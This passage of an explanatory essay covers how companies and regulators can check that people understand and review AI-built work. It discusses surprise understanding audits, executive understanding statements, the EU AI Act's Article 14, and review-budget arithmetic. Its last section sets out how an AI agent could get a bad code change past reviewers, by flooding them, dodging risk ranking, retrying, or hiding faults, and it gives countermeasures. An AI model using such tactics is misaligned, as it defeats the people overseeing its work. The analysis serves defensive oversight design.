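An audit covers one *contribution*, a unit of work such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may contain hundreds of code changes. The contributors are the people who directed the work and accepted the results, and they are responsible for all of it, however much AI did. The auditors prepare without telling the contributors, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to study the work first. They ask questions for up to about 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display things but not to produce answers.

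The contributors need different depths of understanding for different subjects:

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| The design, how the code behaves, and why the team worked as it did | Thorough |
| The main findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than is normal in the industry |

The last row is a sensible concession, because nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside a large model. But it means a team could pass every audit without being able to predict what its model will do, so an argument that depends on predicting the model needs evidence besides the audits.

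Bodkin and colleagues are most specific about what happens when people don't understand. After a failed audit, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the contributors have filled the gap. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw earlier releases. A contribution also goes on hold if the meeting isn't held in time, so a team gains nothing by missing it. When an expert who worked on an important system leaves, the people who build on her work there have about two months to show that they understand it.

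The auditors can examine only a sample. If a quarter of all audits would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. By the same calculation, a failure rate of one percent would require 459. For a trial, Bodkin and colleagues suggest 22 audits in three months, at about two a week. These would take the auditors around 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150. At this rate, 459 audits would take more than four years and about 21,000 auditor-hours.

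These failure rates count only the people the auditors catch. Suppose contributors do not understand a quarter of the contributions, but in 30 percent of those cases they talk their way through the meeting. Contributors then fail 17.5 percent of audits, and the auditors need 24 audits instead of 17.

Audits, like random code reviews, are suited to finding widespread problems. Bodkin and colleagues designed them to detect a general loss of understanding, and would rely on warning signs to choose what to audit when failures are rarer. A single engineer who approves one dangerous change without understanding it will probably not be audited.

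The 150 hours for the company's staff also leave out the time people would need to understand their everyday work well enough to pass, which is probably the largest demand on the company's time. If fifty engineers each needed five more hours a week, that would add up to 250 hours a week, more than the whole three-month trial would take from its staff. An audit can show that people had too little time or the wrong kind of help, but not how much more time they need. The company would have to work that out from its own records.

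No company has tried these audits yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. That access would make a trial easier, but neither agreement includes testing what staff understand.

### A minimum level of understanding

Relying on AI can weaken people's grasp of the work, so Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the minimum understanding that people must keep to oversee AI. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as the level below which oversight becomes empty. People would take regular tests without AI help, and their institution would have to act if they fell below the threshold.

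Such tests would help with the entry for people, because a company could report its reviewers' scores as well as their years at the company. But reviewers can keep all their skills and still lack the time to use them. An engineer might do very well on a quarterly test but have only three minutes to review each change.

### What the person in charge does not understand

The executive who decides whether to release a system usually understands it much less well than the engineers do. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find out whether she understands it well enough to make that decision. Some of them had also worked on the review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

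Under their method, a document called the *Understanding Basis* explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. The executive then makes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which she claims that her own understanding is sufficient too. It covers four things:

- the decision itself
- the way she has framed the decision, and why
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
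- the argument that the system is safe

For each of these subjects, she must show that she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise her view. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters. There are 20 combinations of subject and ability, so even at ten minutes each, testing one executive would take more than three hours.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Working out what the executive making the decision needed to understand led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also had to deal with three timing problems. The company might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the AI might become more capable while the safety claim was still in force, and some of the code might already be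 in robots that customers had bought. They devised tests of the executive's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is not yet known whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands from one who has only been well briefed.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the view that people will never fully understand the software they protect. He thinks partial understanding is acceptable if the people who rely on it do six things: state its limits and assumptions, provide evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible, list what remains unknown, make sure someone can act on it, and keep it up to date.

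Understanding has to be kept up to date, so the template also needs an expiry date for any claim about who understands a program that AI agents change thousands of times a week. Dykstra proposes measuring *invalidation latency*, which is roughly how long people go on relying on a claim after a change has made it false. Suppose an AI system updates the software in an insulin pump on Monday, and the engineers rely on last month's review until Friday. For four days, they are relying on an understanding of the old software.

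Dykstra also gives a reason to be strict about the entry for help. People tend to say when they are unsure, and their colleagues learn to interpret how they say it, but current AI systems sound almost equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. A reviewer with half an hour therefore cannot use signs of hesitation to decide which parts of an AI's summary to check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

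European law already requires some people to understand AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including some that serve as safety components in products. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the people overseeing such a system to be able "to properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machine output.

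The article qualifies all of this with the words "as appropriate and proportionate" and specifies no number of hours, depth of understanding or error rate. This is reasonable, because one law has to cover very different systems and no single number of hours would suit them all. But a company could give its overseers a one-hour course or a six-month one and argue in either case that they properly understand the system.

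The article is more specific about certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt police, migration and border authorities if they consider this disproportionate. The rule therefore sets the number of checkers and requires them to check every identification, but it doesn't specify how long they must spend on each one. Because the software tends to confuse people who look alike, the two checkers may well make the same mistake.

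Technical standards could supply the missing details. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, shows that the bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still writing the others. Partly because of the delay, the EU has postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The standards bodies therefore still have time to require companies to state how long their overseers get.

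### Are the numbers too precise?

A critic could say that "half an hour" and "70 percent" make a guess look like a measurement. For a similar reason, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case decided against numerical scores for how strongly each piece of evidence supported each claim. The numbers would have been highly subjective, so the reviewers reported only verbal grades such as "weak confirmation".

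Hours are easier to count than the strength of evidence, and a company can give a range where it is unsure. Suppose engineers take between 20 minutes and an hour to review one change to the payment software, and find between 50 and 90 percent of serious faults. In 1,000 hours they can review between 10 and 30 percent of the changes, so the chance of catching a single bad one is between 5 and 27 percent. Even at 27 percent, the company should not claim that its reviewers would catch a lone backdoor. With 20 independent bad changes, the chance of catching at least one is between 64 and 99.8 percent. That range is wide enough to affect a decision, so the company has reason to measure its reviewers' speed and accuracy more carefully.

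The half-hour figure is also a simplification, because some changes take two minutes and others take a day. Barrett and colleagues borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term *felicitous falsehood* for a simplification that is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, and they want decision-makers to identify and defend these. An average of half an hour is probably close enough for deciding how many engineers to hire, but it could be badly wrong for deciding whether one unusually complicated change was reviewed for long enough.

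Numbers can also do harm after a company publishes them. If managers check that every review lasts half an hour, an engineer can leave a change open on her screen while she answers her email. The company is harder to fool if it plants faults in some changes, without telling her which ones, and checks how many she finds.

### Reviewers with different abilities

An average can hide large differences between people. If half of the fifty engineers find 90 percent of serious faults and the other half find 50 percent, the average is still 70. As long as the program assigns changes at random, the chance of catching a single bad change stays at 14 percent. But if the author of a change can choose who reviews it, that chance could fall to 10 percent. If none of the fifty knows much about encryption, the chance of catching a fault in the encryption code could be close to zero.

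The company could test every engineer, but this takes time too. Estimating the team's average to within about nine percentage points would take around 100 planted faults, or 50 hours of reviewing. Estimating each engineer's rate as precisely would take 100 faults per engineer and 2,500 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of the whole team's review time. Most companies would have to settle for the team's average, random assignment and a separate list of people who can review specialised code.

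Differences between people are therefore a reason to fill in the template rather than abandon it. A claim about "human reviewers" in general hides these differences, but an outsider can test a claim about fifty particular engineers.

### What if the AI knows the budget?

An AI agent that wanted to get a bad change past the engineers could plan around the published claim that they read a fifth of the changes and spend half an hour on each. Dykstra warns that attackers benefit from what defenders do not understand, and that an attacker needs only one gap in a system that defenders have to protect as a whole.

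Keeping the budget secret would not help much, because an agent inside the company could estimate it from the number of engineers and how quickly they approve changes. Cryptographers design systems assuming that an attacker knows everything except the key. A company could similarly publish its whole procedure and keep secret only which changes the program will pick.

An agent that knows the procedure could try to overwhelm the engineers by submitting more changes. If they had the same 1,000 hours for 20,000 changes, they could review only 10 percent, and the chance of catching a single bad change would fall from 14 percent to 7 percent. Under the rewritten claim, every change beyond the first 10,000 has to wait, which prevents this.

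The agent could also make its bad change look routine. Companies often use software to pick out the riskiest changes for review, which works well against ordinary mistakes. If the riskiest 2,000 changes contained 80 percent of the serious faults, the engineers would catch a given serious fault 56 percent of the time instead of 14 percent. But if the agent knew how the software ranked changes and kept its bad change out of the top 2,000, nobody would review it. To guard against this, the company could spend 1,500 reviews on the riskiest changes and 500 on changes chosen at random from the rest. A bad change that escaped the ranking would then have a 4 percent chance of being caught.

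Even purely random choice does not protect the company from an agent that keeps trying. With a 14 percent chance of catching each attempt, the engineers would miss an average of six bad changes before they caught one. When they catch one, they therefore need to go back over that agent's earlier work, and the time budget should include hours for this.

No method of choosing which changes to review will help if the agent can write a fault that takes three hours to find. To learn how serious this problem is, the company would have to repeat its tests with faults that another AI had tried to hide. If the engineers found 20 percent of those faults instead of 70 percent, they would catch a single bad change 4 percent of the time. The agent would have to make about 74 bad changes, rather than 20, for the engineers to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.
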